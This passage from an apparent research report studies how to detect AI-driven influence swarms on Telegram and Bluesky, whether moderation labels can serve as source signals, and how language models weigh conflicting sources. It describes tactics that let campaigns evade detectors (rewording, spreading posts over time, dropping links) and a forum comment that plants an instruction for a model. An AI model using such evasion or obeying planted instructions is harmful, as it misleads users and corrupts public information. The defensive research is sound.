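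Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested which traces such a campaign would leave. They collected posts from 195 public Telegram channels, most of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, among other subjects. They then had a language model write posts for 5 to 20 invented channels and added these to the data without publishing them. Each invented channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels took part.

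| Trace | AUC when the campaign leaves it | AUC when the campaign avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, with a vaguer story) |

Checking for shared links, like checking for identical text, gave perfect detection when the campaign used that tactic and none when it didn't. An operator with a language model can easily reword posts, spread them out and leave out links. Similar meaning is harder to avoid because the channels have to promote the same story. The detector even matched English posts with Russian ones.

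The detector was impractical for finding the quiet campaigns, despite the high AUCs in the bottom right of the table. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the quiet campaign. Catching 8 of the 10 channels in the harder of the two quiet campaigns meant also flagging 16.6 percent of the ordinary channels, or about 32. The ordinary channels it flagged were disproportionately news aggregators and outlets that repeat each other, and some political groups were affected far more than others.

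The test may have made detection look easier or harder than it is in practice. The invented channels had only two weeks of history, whereas a real operation might use old accounts. But each detector used only one trace and ignored account history, even though a short history might have exposed the new channels.

Evidence from other campaigns also suggests that swarms leave some traces. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examined 1,140 coordinated AI bots and as many human accounts. The bots could look normal individually, but they posted and interacted in very similar ways. They also changed the content of their posts more than the humans did, so too much variety may be a clue. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared influence operations from 2016 and 2024. Simultaneous bursts of posts on unrelated subjects had almost disappeared by 2024, but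 62.5 percent of the 2024 posts coincided with others promoting the same narrative. A detector that groups posts by narrative before comparing their times might still have found those posts.

Similarity in meaning between posts will become a weaker sign of coordination if ordinary users also write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model wrote most of the ordinary channels' posts too. The typical ordinary channel's coordination score was about 40 times as high as in the real data, and the meaning-based detector's AUC fell to around 0.6.

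In the simulation, the detector also wrongly flagged as campaign members several ordinary channels that had read the campaign's posts and restated its story in their own words. It would be unfair to accuse these channels of taking part, but correct to judge that they aren't independent sources, because repeating the campaign's story adds no new evidence that it is true.

An AI system could limit the influence of even an undetected swarm by assuming that the errors of all unfamiliar accounts are slightly correlated. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, any number of agreeing accounts would count as at most ten independent ones. But if a thousand unfamiliar customers really had tested a product independently, the system would discard nearly all of the evidence in their agreement.

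## Can labels made for human readers serve as input to an AI system?

AI developers who want account signals may not need to build a detector, because independent labelers on Bluesky already publish findings about how accounts behave in a form any program can read. But these labels are meant to help people decide what to see, whereas an AI system has to decide how much a post should affect its answer.

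### Stackable labeling

In March 2024, Bluesky opened its labeling system so that anyone can run a labeler and users choose which ones to follow. Bluesky (2024) called this "stackable" because the independent services add to the company's own moderation. Its example was an imaginary labeler called Spider Shield, which marks photos of spiders. People who are afraid of spiders could subscribe to hide those photos without changing what anyone else sees.

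When the app requests posts, it sends the server a list of the labelers the user follows. The server returns the posts with those labelers' labels attached, and the app hides, covers or shows each post according to the user's settings. Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* sets a limit of 10 labelers per request. The Bluesky app always includes the company's own labeler, so users can add up to nine others.

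An AI system could request labels in the same way or get them directly from each labeler. Bluesky tells labelers to offer a live stream of all their labels and a way to look up the labels on individual posts or accounts. Some software already acts on another party's labels without asking each reader. For example, Blacksky, a community with its own app and feeds on the network, uses Bluesky's labels to keep sexually explicit images out of its main feeds.

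### What a label contains

The table shows the fields that AT Protocol lists for a label, with an invented example.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| src | The labeler that issued it | A labeler's permanent ID |
| uri | The account or post it applies to | An account's permanent ID |
| cid (optional) | The exact version of a post | None |
| val | The label's short name | mass-follow-mid |
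| neg (optional) | Whether it withdraws an earlier label | None |
| cts | When the labeler created it | May 3, 14:10 |
| exp | When it expires | May 4, 14:10 |

The labeler also signs each label, which lets software confirm who issued it but not whether it is right. None of these fields records the labeler's evidence or confidence, so a label issued after a month of investigation looks the same as one that a program issued in half a second.

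In *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bluesky protocol engineer Bryan Newbold distinguishes annotation labels, such as "spam", which give a reason, from action labels, such as "!hide", which only specify what an app should do. An AI system that finds "!hide" on an item can't tell from the label whether the problem was a lie or an insult.

It also matters whether a label applies to a post or an account. In the Bluesky app, a label on a post affects only that post, while a label on an account puts a warning on everything the account has published. This may suit someone who wants to avoid a spammer, but if an AI system treated account labels the same way, a label issued today would count against an accurate post from three years ago.

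### Labelers that track behavior

Hailey's Labeler is one person's project, and its rules are public in hailey.at's *Osprey ATProto Ruleset*. The table shows some of the rules from the first published version, and the rules may have changed since.

| Finding | What triggers the label | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass following | 300 follows in 30 minutes by an account that is at most a day old, has at most 100 followers, or follows at least 5,000 more accounts than follow it | 24 hours |
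| New-account replies | 10 replies to other people in the account's first hour, with almost no other posts | 7 days |
| Inauthentic fundraising | A link to a listed fundraising site from an account that is at most 3 days old and has at most 5 posts | 7 days |
| Shopping spam | 15 posts with shopping links in 30 minutes | No expiry |
| Some blocks | 20 blocks by other users in 24 hours | 3 days |

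The labeler therefore does use account age and rates of activity. It looks for bursts of particular actions rather than average posts per day, which many of the detectors described earlier use.

Some of these labels are close to plain facts. Follows are public on Bluesky, so anyone could check whether an account had followed 300 others in half an hour. The evidence for the fundraising label doesn't establish that an account is inauthentic. The rule finds new accounts that link to fundraisers, which would include someone who joined Bluesky to ask for help after a house fire. The label's full description includes the word "likely", but software that reads only the short name, "inauth-fundraising", would miss that qualification.

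The code doesn't always match the descriptions either. The label for accounts with "100+" blocks in a day applies at 75. A label for new accounts that use slurs seems meant to last seven days, but a mix-up between hours and seconds in the code sets its expiry 69 years ahead. These are ordinary mistakes for a small project, and outsiders can find them because the code is public. Still, a developer who relied on the descriptions would misunderstand some labels.

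Skywatch, another independent labeler, relies more on text. According to skywatch.blue's *skywatch-automod*, its software looks for patterns in posts, web addresses, usernames and profiles. It also tracks some behavior and can label accounts that break several of its rules within a set period or create too many starter packs, which are lists of accounts that newcomers can follow all at once. Skywatch tracks starter packs because people use them to collect followers quickly, though many who join such schemes are sincere.

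Skywatch has also written code to label new accounts that reply to selected people, such as the targets of a harassment campaign. The sample settings in this change, titled *Added functionality to detect accounts created specifically to harrass, spam, or astroturf*, would catch accounts that were less than seven days old when the campaign began. The published list of people to monitor was empty, so the code doesn't show that Skywatch has used this check.

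A labeler can correct a mistake by withdrawing the label or letting it expire. Skywatch Blue told one user that "over zealous automation" had caught them and that the problem was now fixed. But labelers don't have to accept reports, so some errors may last until someone notices them. Skywatch Blue also said that about 60 percent of the reports it gets about accounts, and 90 percent of those about posts, concern things it doesn't label. If users misunderstand a labeler's purpose this often, AI developers could too.

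### A label about school fees

Some labels have nothing to do with trust. *Private School Labeler on Bluesky* (Willison, 2024) describes a service that labels British public figures' accounts with the private school they attended and its current fees. Willison was delighted by this "subversive" use of a moderation tool.

A label saying that a broadcaster went to an expensive school uses the same format as a spam warning. An AI system that lowered an account's source weight for each label would therefore give less weight to the broadcaster because of their schooling. To avoid this, a developer would have to decide what each label means for accuracy and ignore any label that nobody has assessed. The developer would also have to keep updating these decisions, because labelers keep changing their definitions. In August 2025, for example, Shadowbanner (2025) announced that it was renaming and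 refining its labels, and that the new names would also apply to older posts.

### How much labeling is about account behavior?

Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, studied the system soon after it opened. By May 2024 there were 62 labelers, 36 of which had issued at least one label. Independent labelers produced 88.7 percent of all labels in April, but the largest only marked images that lacked a text description. Posts made up 99.6 percent of the labeled items and accounts 0.23 percent.

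Comparing labelers could in principle show how reliable they are, but their labels rarely overlapped. Of the 3.16 million labeled items, 3.2 percent had labels from more than one service, and only nine had the same label from two labelers. Most labelers covered different subjects, and there was no shared vocabulary, so two labelers could describe the same problem in different words. The lack of matching labels therefore doesn't mean that they disagreed.

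More recent figures cover only the company's own labeler. Bluesky (2026) reports that it applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, 95 percent of them automatically. Two labels for sexual content, "adult" and "suggestive", made up 86 percent of the total, and none of the 12 most common labels means that a post is false.

Only 3.4 percent of Bluesky's labels, or about 566,000, applied to whole accounts. Roughly two thirds of those were "needs-review", which the company applies automatically during spam attacks until a moderator can look at the account. This label marks a suspicion, so an AI system would be wrong to treat it as a finding of guilt.

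Bluesky usually removes the accounts it is most certain about instead of labeling them. In 2025 it took down 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations, identified mainly by their behavior. An AI system that had saved posts from such an account could learn more from the account's disappearance than from any label.

Neither source shows how often the labels are correct. Balduf and colleagues didn't check this, and Bluesky says its detection of adult images is exceptionally accurate without giving an error rate. Bluesky reports that fewer than 1 percent of its users appealed a moderation decision in 2025, but people may leave a wrong label unchallenged because they haven't noticed it or don't care.

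### From "hide" to "probably false"

People often hide posts that they believe are true. Balduf and colleagues found a labeler that marked spoilers for the video game *Final Fantasy 14*. Spoilers are accurate by definition, so a system that interpreted "hide" as "probably false" would misjudge them.

AT Protocol's *Moderation* separates speech from reach, meaning people can publish freely while labels help determine who sees their posts. An AI search tool that ranks a labeled post lower is changing the post's reach, which is close to what labels are for. To justify also treating the post's claims as less likely to be true, a developer would need the label's likelihood ratio, which depends on how often the label appears on true and false claims. None of the labelers described here publishes that figure.

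The absence of a label is even harder to interpret, because the account may be honest or nobody may have checked it. Suppose 5 percent of accounts are manipulators and, among the accounts it checks, a labeler flags 90 percent of manipulators and 1 percent of honest accounts. The table shows what an AI system should conclude if the labeler checks every account or only a random tenth of them.

| | Labeler checks every account | Labeler checks 10% of accounts |
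|---|---|---|
| Chance that a labeled account is a manipulator | 83% | 83% |
| Chance that an unlabeled account is a manipulator | 0.5% | 4.6% |

A label means the same in both cases, but when coverage is low, the system can infer almost nothing from a missing label. AT Protocol has no standard label for "checked and found clean", although a labeler could create one.

Even a labeler that monitors the whole network can miss things. If the software behind Hailey's Labeler can't find an account's age, the rules treat the account as about 32 years old, so it can't receive the fundraising or new-account reply labels. The labeler's list of fundraising sites also omits gofundme.com, GoFundMe's main address. The mass-following label expires after a day, so an account without that label may have followed 300 strangers last week.

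### Labelers as judges of evidence

Bluesky users choose their labelers, usually know why a post is hidden and can often open it anyway. A bad labeler mostly affects its subscribers, who can stop using it. If an AI developer used the same labeler, the labeler's mistakes could affect millions of people who had never heard of it. They also wouldn't see the posts that the system had discounted, so they would be unlikely to notice a problem.

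The labelers haven't agreed to this use of their labels either. Someone who labels spam in their spare time may accept a few mistakes because each does little harm to the person labeled. They might set stricter rules if they knew that a popular chatbot would discount everything the account wrote. Newbold expects moderation services to be the hardest part of the network to sustain, both financially and for the people involved. He also wants to keep popular commercial apps from profiting from the network without contributing enough to its safety. An AI company that used volunteers' labels for free would be open to the same complaint.

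The strongest argument for using labels as input to an AI system is that they are public and intended for reuse. Bluesky said in its 2024 announcement that a labeler built for one app should work in others, and that labels might eventually help with curation or verification. Reading them isn't in itself a breach of trust, but that doesn't make them good evidence about a claim.

Some labelers are designed for purposes closer to what an AI system needs. Hypercerts' *Labelers* describes services that rate the quality of records and flag likely test data so that other apps can use the results. Lead Stories' *Bluesky Labeling Service for Fact Checkers* invites accredited fact-checking organizations to contribute to a labeler that the fact-checker Lead Stories is building. A fact-check addresses the claim itself, so an AI system wouldn't have to infer anything from the account's behavior, but fact-checkers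 can examine only a small fraction of posts.

### Account information from the platform itself

A platform can describe its accounts using data that independent labelers don't have. In November 2025, X added an "About this account" panel to user profiles. It shows when the account joined, how many times it has changed its username, and the country or region where X believes it is based.

The panel listed foreign locations for several popular accounts that presented themselves as American. Such a mismatch can be better evidence of deception than most behavioral labels, because it contradicts the account's own claim. A foreign location is much weaker evidence if the account never claimed to be anywhere else.

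The joining date and the number of username changes come from X's records. The country is an estimate, and users soon reported errors. It can be changed by travel or by a VPN, a service that makes someone appear to connect from another place. X quickly withdrew a separate field showing where each account was created because the data was unreliable for older accounts. An AI system that used the panel should therefore treat the joining date as much more certain than the country.

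X's panel would also give a developer less choice than Bluesky's labels, because only X can produce the panel's information. Outsiders can't check the private data behind the country estimate. If X got an account's country wrong, an AI system would have no competing labeler to consult.

### Who should choose the labelers?

An AI system could use the labelers that each user already follows on Bluesky. This would preserve the user's choice, but subscriptions are private, so users would have to connect their Bluesky accounts. Many people who use AI systems don't have one. Settings chosen for browsing may also be wrong for an AI system's answers. Someone who hides *Final Fantasy 14* spoilers while browsing may still want a complete answer when they ask how the story ends. And people who follow labelers that share their politics could get answers that leave out the other side's evidence.

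Alternatively, the developer could choose the labels. A careful developer would start with those that have published rules and describe a specific action, then check a sample of claims by labeled and unlabeled accounts on similar subjects. If 30 percent of the claims from labeled accounts were false, compared with 28 percent of the others, the label would hardly be worth using. The developer would have to repeat the test when the rules changed, and check for expired or withdrawn labels before each answer. Paying the labelers would be fair and might help them keep running; 16 of the 62 in Balduf and colleagues' study weren't working.

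Even then, the benefit would be limited to the AT Protocol network. Bluesky's labels don't cover Reddit, the main source of user-generated pages in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The system could also show labels to the user without changing any source weights. A note beside a citation might read "Hailey's Labeler: this account made at least 10 replies in its first hour". Users could see who made the judgment and decide whether it matters for their question. The system would need to add the note after the model writes its answer, because a model that saw the label beforehand might discount the post anyway. This option is the easiest to defend while the accuracy of the labels is unknown, but users would have to work out what an unfamiliar label implies about a claim, which is difficult.

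## What do language models do with information about a source?

If an AI system puts an account signal in the prompt beside a post, the effect depends on how the model uses it. Three studies from 2026 gave models conflicting claims, along with information about where the claims came from or what supported them, and measured how much that information changed the answers. None tested account age or posting rate. The closest signals they tested were follower counts and a source's past accuracy.

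### Which sources do models favor?

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models that anyone can download, all older than the models behind today's AI search tools. For each question, they gave a model two tables about an invented person, building or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as whether Sarah Kim was born in October 1986 or August 1987, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the subjects were invented, the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

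The researchers asked each question without sources, then again with one table attributed to, say, a civil registry and the other to a social media user. They measured the change in the probability that the model gave to an answer:

source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

Suppose a model gives the answer 1986 a probability of 50 percent without sources. If this rises to 65 percent when a registry supports 1986 and a social media user supports 1987, the model's preference for the registry is 15 points. Many models tend to pick the first table or the second regardless of what it contains, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

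All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. Across all the models, government came first and newspapers second. That order makes sense for the facts in this test, such as birth dates and building capacities, which official records often cover, but it would make less sense for questions about experience, such as whether a vacuum cleaner lasts.

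The models also favored accounts with at least 1,000 followers over accounts with fewer than 100. They favored newspapers with a larger circulation too, but this preference disappeared when the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers. Models therefore already respond to at least one account signal, follower count, without being told what it means. It isn't clear that they are right to favor accounts with more followers, because Vosoughi and colleagues and Számely and colleagues report conflicting results on whether people who share unreliable material have more followers or fewer.

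Usernames had no consistent effect. Some models favored handles that looked like real names, such as @Joshua_Reyes, and others favored handles like @GrantedMortal7505.

A developer can't find out how a model treats sources just by asking it. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favored the same source as when they chose between claims, only more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, they significantly favored one source when asked and the other when choosing.

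When the researchers added "Can't be answered" to the choices, 9 of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12 percent or less, even though two sources contradicted each other and nothing else in the prompt could show which was right.

### When repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and gave the users' answer extra support in three ways.

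| Support for the social media answer | Average shift | Answer the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6 points | Government |

The models responded mostly to repeated text. Adding a second user made little difference, whether or not the table appeared again. This is nearly the opposite of how they should weigh evidence under the effective-number formula, since a copy adds almost none.

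Instructing the models to assess credibility, and telling them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice", reduced the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking of sources.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. They also penalized the copy for departing from the original when nothing was repeated. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim that conflicted with a government one from 45.9 to 9.55 points, or by 79.2 percent. The effect of repeating a social media claim fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The copy kept 72.5 percent of the original's preference for government sources over unsourced claims.

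The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source. But the result comes from one small model, tested on the same simple tables.

Repetition may be less of a problem in newer systems. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash responded strongly to extra sources that seemed distinct but hardly at all to copies of a single source. Gemini 3 Flash is newer and was reading web pages, whereas the 13 older models had to choose a letter immediately without reasoning. Either difference could explain the result. Even if newer models discount plain copies, a manipulator can still post the same claim from several accounts in different words.

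### Recognizing the better source without using it

A model might ignore information about a source because it doesn't understand the information, or it might understand the information and still not act on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured understanding and action separately in 13 models, using 500 invented scenarios. In the main test, two sources disagreed about something like a schedule or the location of an object. One source's earlier reports had been right 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 times out of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

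A model that always chooses the source with the better record changes its choice with every swap and has a swap effect of 100 points, while a model that ignores the records scores 0. The researchers also asked the models, in separate requests, which source had the better record. The table shows results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect |
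|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six could tell which source had done better, but what they did with this knowledge ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. (Some of the smaller models in the study failed at the recognition step too.)

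The researchers didn't define a correct choice, but a calculation suggests one. If the two answers seem equally likely at first and we take the records at face value, a report from the better source has a likelihood ratio of 7. The other source is right only half the time, so its report has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. The better source's answer is therefore 87.5 percent likely to be true. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol chose correctly every time, and GPT-5.4 mostly ignored strong evidence.

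Some models responded more to irrelevant features than to the sources' records. Changing the order of the reports moved the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points, while swapping the records moved them by 0.7 points. Models also sometimes found differences between equally accurate sources. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, GPT-5.4 recognized the tie 4.3 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 did so 31.7 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Sol did so 99 percent of the time.

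Zhang, Jiang and Lu also tried to make three Qwen models use the records more. Adding a plain restatement of the relevant facts raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a structured list made no clear further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models.

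The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never rose above 0.6 points with any prompt. The rule did make the model much more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate evidence, so the model wasn't simply ignoring it.

### Do models notice when reports share an origin?

The researchers tested that kind of sensitivity by having two messengers deliver reports that came from either one original observation or two. In a combined test, they varied independence together with the sources' records and the quality of the evidence. The table shows how much each model's choices changed when the evidence was separate instead of shared.

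| Model | Two messengers | Combined test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 points | 70.2 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 42.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 35.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0 points | 0.4 points |

GPT-5.4 hardly used the sources' records but responded most to independence. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse in the combined test, where the records moved its choices by 94.3 points and may have left little room for other information to affect them. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will handle one kind of source information well because it handles another well.

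Repeating a single report affected these newer models differently. It moved GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 17.3 points in one direction, and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the other.

The scenarios gave the models enough information to trace each report to its origin. Forum posts rarely include that information, so even a model as sensitive to independence as GPT-5.4 would need something like a coordination detector to identify which posts share an origin.

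### Impossible numbers and the effect of warnings

Sometimes the claim itself contains evidence of unreliability that the model could check. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the key tests, one source disagreed with the others and sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics. One example was a study of 2,400 customers with a 95 percent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when a sample that size should give an interval of 3 to 4 points.

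When the models received this claim alone with instructions to review its statistics, they identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. They did worse in other fields, identifying an implausibly high correlation in public health 20 to 97 percent of the time and an impossible p-value in marketing at most 23 percent of the time. They also criticized every valid claim they received under these instructions, so their criticism was a sign of a bad claim only if it named the right flaw.

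In the group chat, the researchers measured how far the dissenter pulled the model's estimate away from the other sources:

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (dissenter's figure − others' average)

An influence score of 0 means the model sided with the others, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one case, the others put customer retention at about 82 percent and the dissenter said 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the dissenter's interval was suspiciously narrow, then estimated 52 to 55 percent, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. On average, adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method raised the dissenter's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did.

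Pradhan and Goley looked for an explanation in the internal activity of two of the models. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish valid from impossible figures in one field and tested it in another. The classifier scored 0.87 and 0.88 for the two models when they had read only the claim, but 0.52 and 0.56 when they had read the whole chat (0.5 is guessing). So the knowledge a model shows when asked about a flaw may not be active when the model is combining sources. That could also be true of the models that identified the better record in one request and ignored it in another.

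A warning to evaluate all sources critically changed little. An instruction to verify the statistics lowered the dissenter's influence in all six models, but it did so for valid figures as well as impossible ones. The researchers also tried a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The table gives the dissenter's influence without a warning and with the checklist.

| Model | Impossible figures | Valid figures |
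|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings make models more skeptical of everything rather than more discerning, because every model that trusted the impossible figures substantially less also trusted the valid ones less. This seems too harsh on the top three models. Claude Opus 4.5 treated the two kinds of figures almost identically without a warning, but the gap grew to 0.22 when it was given a checklist of errors. GPT-5.4's trust in valid figures fell by only 0.04. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, discounted valid figures heavily, and in OLMo and Qwen the checklist increased the influence of the impossible figures.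 A real developer also couldn't write such a checklist without knowing in advance which errors would appear.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave, and both documents cover material that a model retrieves. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the first version of OpenAI's document (2024), which classes tool output as untrusted data and any instructions in it as information with no authority over the model. OpenAI warned in a later version (2025) that instructions hidden in a website could mislead a model.

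The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the hierarchy that decides whose instructions count is fundamentally unchanged, but the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

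The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 takes a similar approach to instructions in documents and search results. It also directs Claude to be suitably skeptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. But the model still has to work out which authors are unreliable on a site that millions of people write for.

A rule for handling instructions doesn't determine which claims a model should believe. If a forum comment contains an order to recommend a certain restaurant, the model can follow the rule and disregard the order. If the comment contains a claim that the restaurant serves the best brunch in Detroit, the rule doesn't apply, and the model has to decide how much to trust the claim. Judging claims seems to be the harder problem, since fake evidence succeeded far more often than hidden instructions in Chen and colleagues' tests.

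### "Account created 9 days ago"

If a developer adds the note "account created 9 days ago" to a forum post, these studies suggest that one model might ignore the note, another might reject every claim in the post, and a third might become less likely to accept claims from any post in the prompt. The effect could also change from one version of a model to the next. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, which come from the same company, differed by more than 90 points in their responses to a source's record.

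A model should usually adjust only slightly for information about a source. In the earlier example, a claim from a flagged account had a likelihood ratio of 2.4, compared with 4 for an ordinary account. If the two accounts disagree about whether a battery lasts two years, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the ordinary account has a 62.5 percent chance of being right. A model that has to choose should always choose the ordinary account's answer, but giving only that answer would hide how close the evidence was.

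Zhang, Jiang and Lu's results can't show whether a model would get this right. They recorded which answer each model chose but not how confident it was, and they tested only one pair of unequal records, 7 out of 8 against 4 out of 8. With a weaker signal, GPT-6 Sol might respond much less or reverse its choice just as completely.

A developer could test this by showing a model the same post three times, once with a note that the account is nine days old, once with a note that it is nine years old, and once with an irrelevant number such as a page ID. The model is using the note properly if its confidence in the claim changes by about as much as the account's age justifies on that forum, and doesn't change with the page ID. The test should also include some posts with no account information, because models favored claims with a named source over claims marked as having no source, and might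 trust a post less when account details are missing.

The wording of the note would also need testing. If the note gives only the account's age, the model has to rely on its own assumptions about new accounts. The Qwen experiments suggest that explaining how to weigh the information could make a large difference, but a strongly worded explanation might make the model too suspicious, as the statistical warnings did. If no wording produces a consistent response, the developer could leave the signal out of the prompt and apply it during ranking, where the developer sets the size of its effect.

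## How could account signals be built into retrieval and answers?

The simplest way to include a source's reliability in a ranking is to multiply it by relevance:

score = similarity × source prior

Similarity measures how closely a passage matches the question in meaning. The source prior is a number between 0 and 1 for how reliable the developer assumes a given type of source to be.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this formula on 120 health documents. They chose the priors themselves: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A forum post with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.38, while a peer-reviewed study with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.475. Since similarity can't exceed 1, no forum post can outrank a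 peer-reviewed study with a similarity above 0.42.

For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, rescored them and kept five. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. "Relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic, and the system didn't write any answers, so the gain doesn't show that the information was better. Ten of the 120 documents contained misleading medical claims that the researchers had planted. These ten documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places when the system ranked by similarity alone and 14 when it used the priors. The number of misleading documents in the top five fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

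The test assumed that metadata reveals which sources are bad. The researchers labeled every planted document as user-generated or AI-generated, so all of them got low priors. On a real forum, a manipulator and an honest user would both get a prior of 0.40.

A developer could give each account its own prior instead, but the evidence about account signals supports only small differences between accounts. In the earlier example, a flag lowered the probability that a claim was true from about 80 to 70 percent. Such small differences may hardly change a ranking. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon varied the priors on four of their questions, a gap of 0.65 between the highest and lowest priors raised the share of relevant results from 0.50 to 0.80, but a gap of 0.25 raised it only to 0.55.

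### Learning from right and wrong answers

A system can also judge how reliable its sources are by the answers they help produce. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws on databases with different owners and keeps two scores for each. A source's reliability score rises when its document contributes to a correct answer and falls when it contributes to a wrong one. Its usefulness score rises when the model bases its answer on the retrieved documents and falls when it doesn't. The more a document influenced the answer, the more the scores change.

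The retrieval system consults sources with higher usefulness scores more often. For ranking, it rescales reliability to run from 0 to 1 and combines it with relevance in the same kind of weighted average that RAVE uses.

The system stores both scores on a blockchain, a shared public record, so that no single party can secretly change them.

The researchers tested the system with six versions of the same Wikipedia documents, corrupted to different degrees. A model that treated all six sources alike answered 37 percent of questions correctly. After 500 warm-up questions, the model using the scores answered 43 to 47 percent correctly, depending on how the system measured each sentence's influence. With only clean documents, it reached 49 percent. When each source held different documents, the scores raised accuracy only from 34 to 37 percent, partly because the system sometimes promoted irrelevant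 documents from reliable sources.

Forums resemble this harder case because users have experience of different things. Forums also have thousands of users rather than six, so few of them would contribute to enough answers to get a meaningful score.

Another difficulty is that somebody has to notice when an answer is wrong. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a method that spreads limited feedback between related documents. It gives similar trust scores to documents that support each other or share a source, and discourages high scores for two documents that contradict each other. In a test where 30 percent of documents had ratings, 31 percent of answers were correct without feedback, 36 percent when the ratings affected only the rated documents, and 49 percent when they also affected related ones.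 In another test, the method still helped when 40 percent of the ratings were wrong.

However, Li and Chen put the true and false documents in separate invented sources, so a correct rating of one document revealed the quality of every other document from that source. Real accounts post a mixture of true and false claims. Without the links between documents from the same source, the share of correct answers was 0.44.

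### Estimating reliability from agreement

If nobody knows the right answers, a system can compare sources with each other. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this in a loop:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Ask a set of factual questions, collect each source's answers and take a weighted vote on each question.
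3. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that matched the winners, ignoring questions it couldn't answer.
4. Recalculate the weights from these reliabilities and vote again, until the weights settle.

With N sources, a source's new weight is N × reliability − 1. If there are nine sources, one with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 7.1, and one with a reliability of 0.1 gets −0.1.

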